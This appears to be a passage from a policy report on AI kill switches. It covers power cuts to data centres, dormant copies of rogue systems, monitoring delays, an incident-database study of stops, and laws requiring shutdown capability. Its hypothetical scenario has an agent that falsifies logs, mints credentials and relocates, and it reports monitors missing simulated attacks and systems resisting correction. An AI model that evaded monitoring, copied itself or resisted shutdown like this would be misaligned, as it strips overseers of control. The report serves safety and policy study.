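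Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a similar distinction in an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Vermeer calls a local cut-off technically trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but considers a global one almost impossible. Vermeer also thinks local cut-offs could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a rogue system from eliminating the threat. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on many devices. Unless people remove those copies before restoring the networks they had shut down, the system could restart and they would have to contain it again. Guaranteeing that a program will not start again therefore requires searching for copies, and the searchers may never know whether they have found them all.

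### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues examine the remedy that many people think of first. They treat it as the last of six steps, after detecting the problem, revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model, having the data centre shut down the machines, and disconnecting the building from the internet. They ask when anyone would reach the sixth step, and choose a scenario well short of a threat to civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

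In their example, a medium-sized company licenses a leading model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The resulting agent runs on rented equipment in a colocation centre, a building where many firms keep their computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The earlier steps fail one after another:

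- The company's monitoring shows nothing because the agent supplies false logs.
- Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials, because it has created new ones and no complete list exists.
- The model's developer cannot shut it down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

A power cut could help here because the machines are in a known place, but it would have to happen before the agent could re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that a cut is unlikely to work on an agent that can move faster than the authorities can detect it and issue an order.

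An order to cut off a rogue agent's electricity could fail in at least five ways in the United States today. For example, the agent may be hard to locate, the site may have backup power, and there are legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself.

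Backup power is a physical obstacle to an enforced stop, because data centres install it to keep running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it did so after data centres lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had several outages in which these systems worked well. According to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that after a power line failed near Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to their own supplies within about 30 seconds. This event was twice the size of a similar one in 2024.

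The US government relies on data centres' ability to run on backup generators. In July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that homes could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some data centres hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that use on-site power as their main supply. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

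Cutting grid power therefore stops an agent only after a long and uncertain delay. If a site stores enough diesel for two days, the agent can keep running for that long, or longer if fuel lorries keep arriving. Someone inside the building could switch off both the generators and the grid supply, or just the right machines. This is why Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily, and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

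### Harm from the stop itself

A stop can also reach much further than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could withdraw the models but had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order.

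The more people depend on a system, the more damage stopping it does. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown that disrupts their daily work. Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water.

Measures against a system that has spread widely could be far more harmful. Gruetzemacher considers shutting down networks and power supplies in extreme cases, but warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment and the supply of food and medicine. The report recommends preparing for this, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect people to get through it. For accidents without a hostile system, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit-breakers that people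 can reset quickly, like the trading halts used by stock markets.

An official deciding whether to shut down a data centre used by both a hospital and a rogue agent cannot assume that designers have worked out the consequences beforehand, as someone at a factory's emergency button can.

### Noticing the problem and deciding to stop

Someone has to decide to use a stop switch, and that person needs evidence, authority and a reason to act. Lacking any of these can delay a stop as much as a hardware fault can.

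The evidence may come from the system itself, as with the false logs in the Brown scenario. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how it responds to warnings. Axios reports that a monitoring program reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so uncertainty leads to a stop, as silence does with a dead-man's switch. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Eventually, the company wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

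A 30-minute deadline counted from an alarm depends on monitoring to raise the alarm promptly. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. These results suggest that the deadline could start very late or never. However, Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not measure the detection rate in ordinary use, and later monitors may do better.

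The people with the authority to stop a system are often not the ones who know it should be stopped. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. Perez finds nothing comparable for AI. The company using a system may be the first to see it causing harm, but can suspend only its own use. The developer can stop the system for everyone but may know less about what happened, and it earns money while the system runs.

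Vermeer told Hall that this last problem remains even where a kill switch is trivial to build. A shutdown is expensive and gives competitors an advantage, so companies have reasons to wait. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A rule agreed in advance, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, leaves less to discretion, but the company that wrote it can change it.

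### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213.

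For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything. They then judged whether a stop had been available and, if not, whether the technology was missing or the legal authority to use it was. If a company withdrew a product after the harm was complete, that did not count as a stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 (80%) |
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
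| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. Perez coded no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of the 632 cases and technical in 126, but this varied greatly with the kind of harm:

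| Kind of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that acts by itself over several steps (all kinds of harm) | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is the most relevant to agents, but it covers only 35 incidents. Six of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. Resistance to being stopped appeared in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

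In many of these incidents nobody gave a stop command, so the 80% figure does not measure how often stop commands fail. A database of reported harm also misses most problems that somebody stopped quietly and in time. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and many involve faked images or false information, where "stopping the system" means something quite different from halting an agent.

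Perez's conclusion that the missing element is usually legal depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the ground that what was lacking was a duty to remove the content. Perez calculates that the legal share would fall from 80% to 68% if the 78 disputed cases settled by this rule counted as technical instead. But the two models often applied the rule without any dispute, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all of those counted as technical, the legal share would be

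(506 − 249) ÷ 632 = 41%.

Using language models to classify the incidents adds another uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance because "no stop" was so common. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they agreed and changed five.

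The finding that most incidents had no stop is more robust than the breakdown between law and technology, which is better treated as a rough indication. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop.

### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something.

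| Law | What it provides | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a means of interruption; companies using them must suspend use if they have reason to see a risk | A running system |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central government agencies can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | A running system |
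| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies can require them to | A running system |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | A service |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Providers must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses | A service |
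| China, rules on human-like AI of 2026 | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat | A service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI content | One customer's use |

Under Korea's older law, a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to, but the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function.

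The AI Act's stop-button requirement, Article 14(4)(e), gives no public authority the power to press the button. It also does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

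No US law specific to AI gives the government power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take proportionate action, and they would have to preserve the model's weights and records. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Hall reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee, and in October Perez listed it as not enacted.

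Other proposals followed in September. McEachran describes the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop guidelines for controlling agents. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order, which his office presented as a step towards an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order with three bills in Congress as proposals to require such switches. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a state bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all versions of it under their control. The chip-security bills would not give anyone a way to stop a misbehaving program.

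None of the seven binding laws, as Perez describes them, requires the stop to be independent of the application. A provider could apparently satisfy the words "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" with a button that sends the program a request. The AI Act comes closest in recital 73, part of its explanatory introduction, which calls for "operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A recital can guide how courts read an article but does not create a duty. The AI Kill Switch Act lists what developers must be able to do, but Perez finds no express requirement for controls in the chips or over the power supply. No law in force covers the servers, chips or electricity that an agent runs on.

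Perez would fill this gap by requiring whoever controls each of the six places to maintain a working stop there. Under this proposal, the equipment that checks and carries out a stop command should operate independently of the agent, and physical machines that an agent controls should have a manual switch that anyone present can use. Colgan and colleagues make the related complaint that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

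### A code that asks the model to accept shutdown

Company policies do not fill the gap either. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found commitments to delay or withhold new models, but no commitment to being able to halt a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 general AI standard asks developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long this would take to reach every user, but it does not require them to build the means to do so.

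In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that instead addresses the model's own behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing tasks. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

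The order of priorities resembles Benavoli and colleagues' recommendation that stop commands take absolute priority. The rule about failing a task also addresses the rule-breaking that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues observed when the permitted procedure could not succeed. If training on the code works, Microsoft's models should resist less often, but stopping them would still depend on the models complying.
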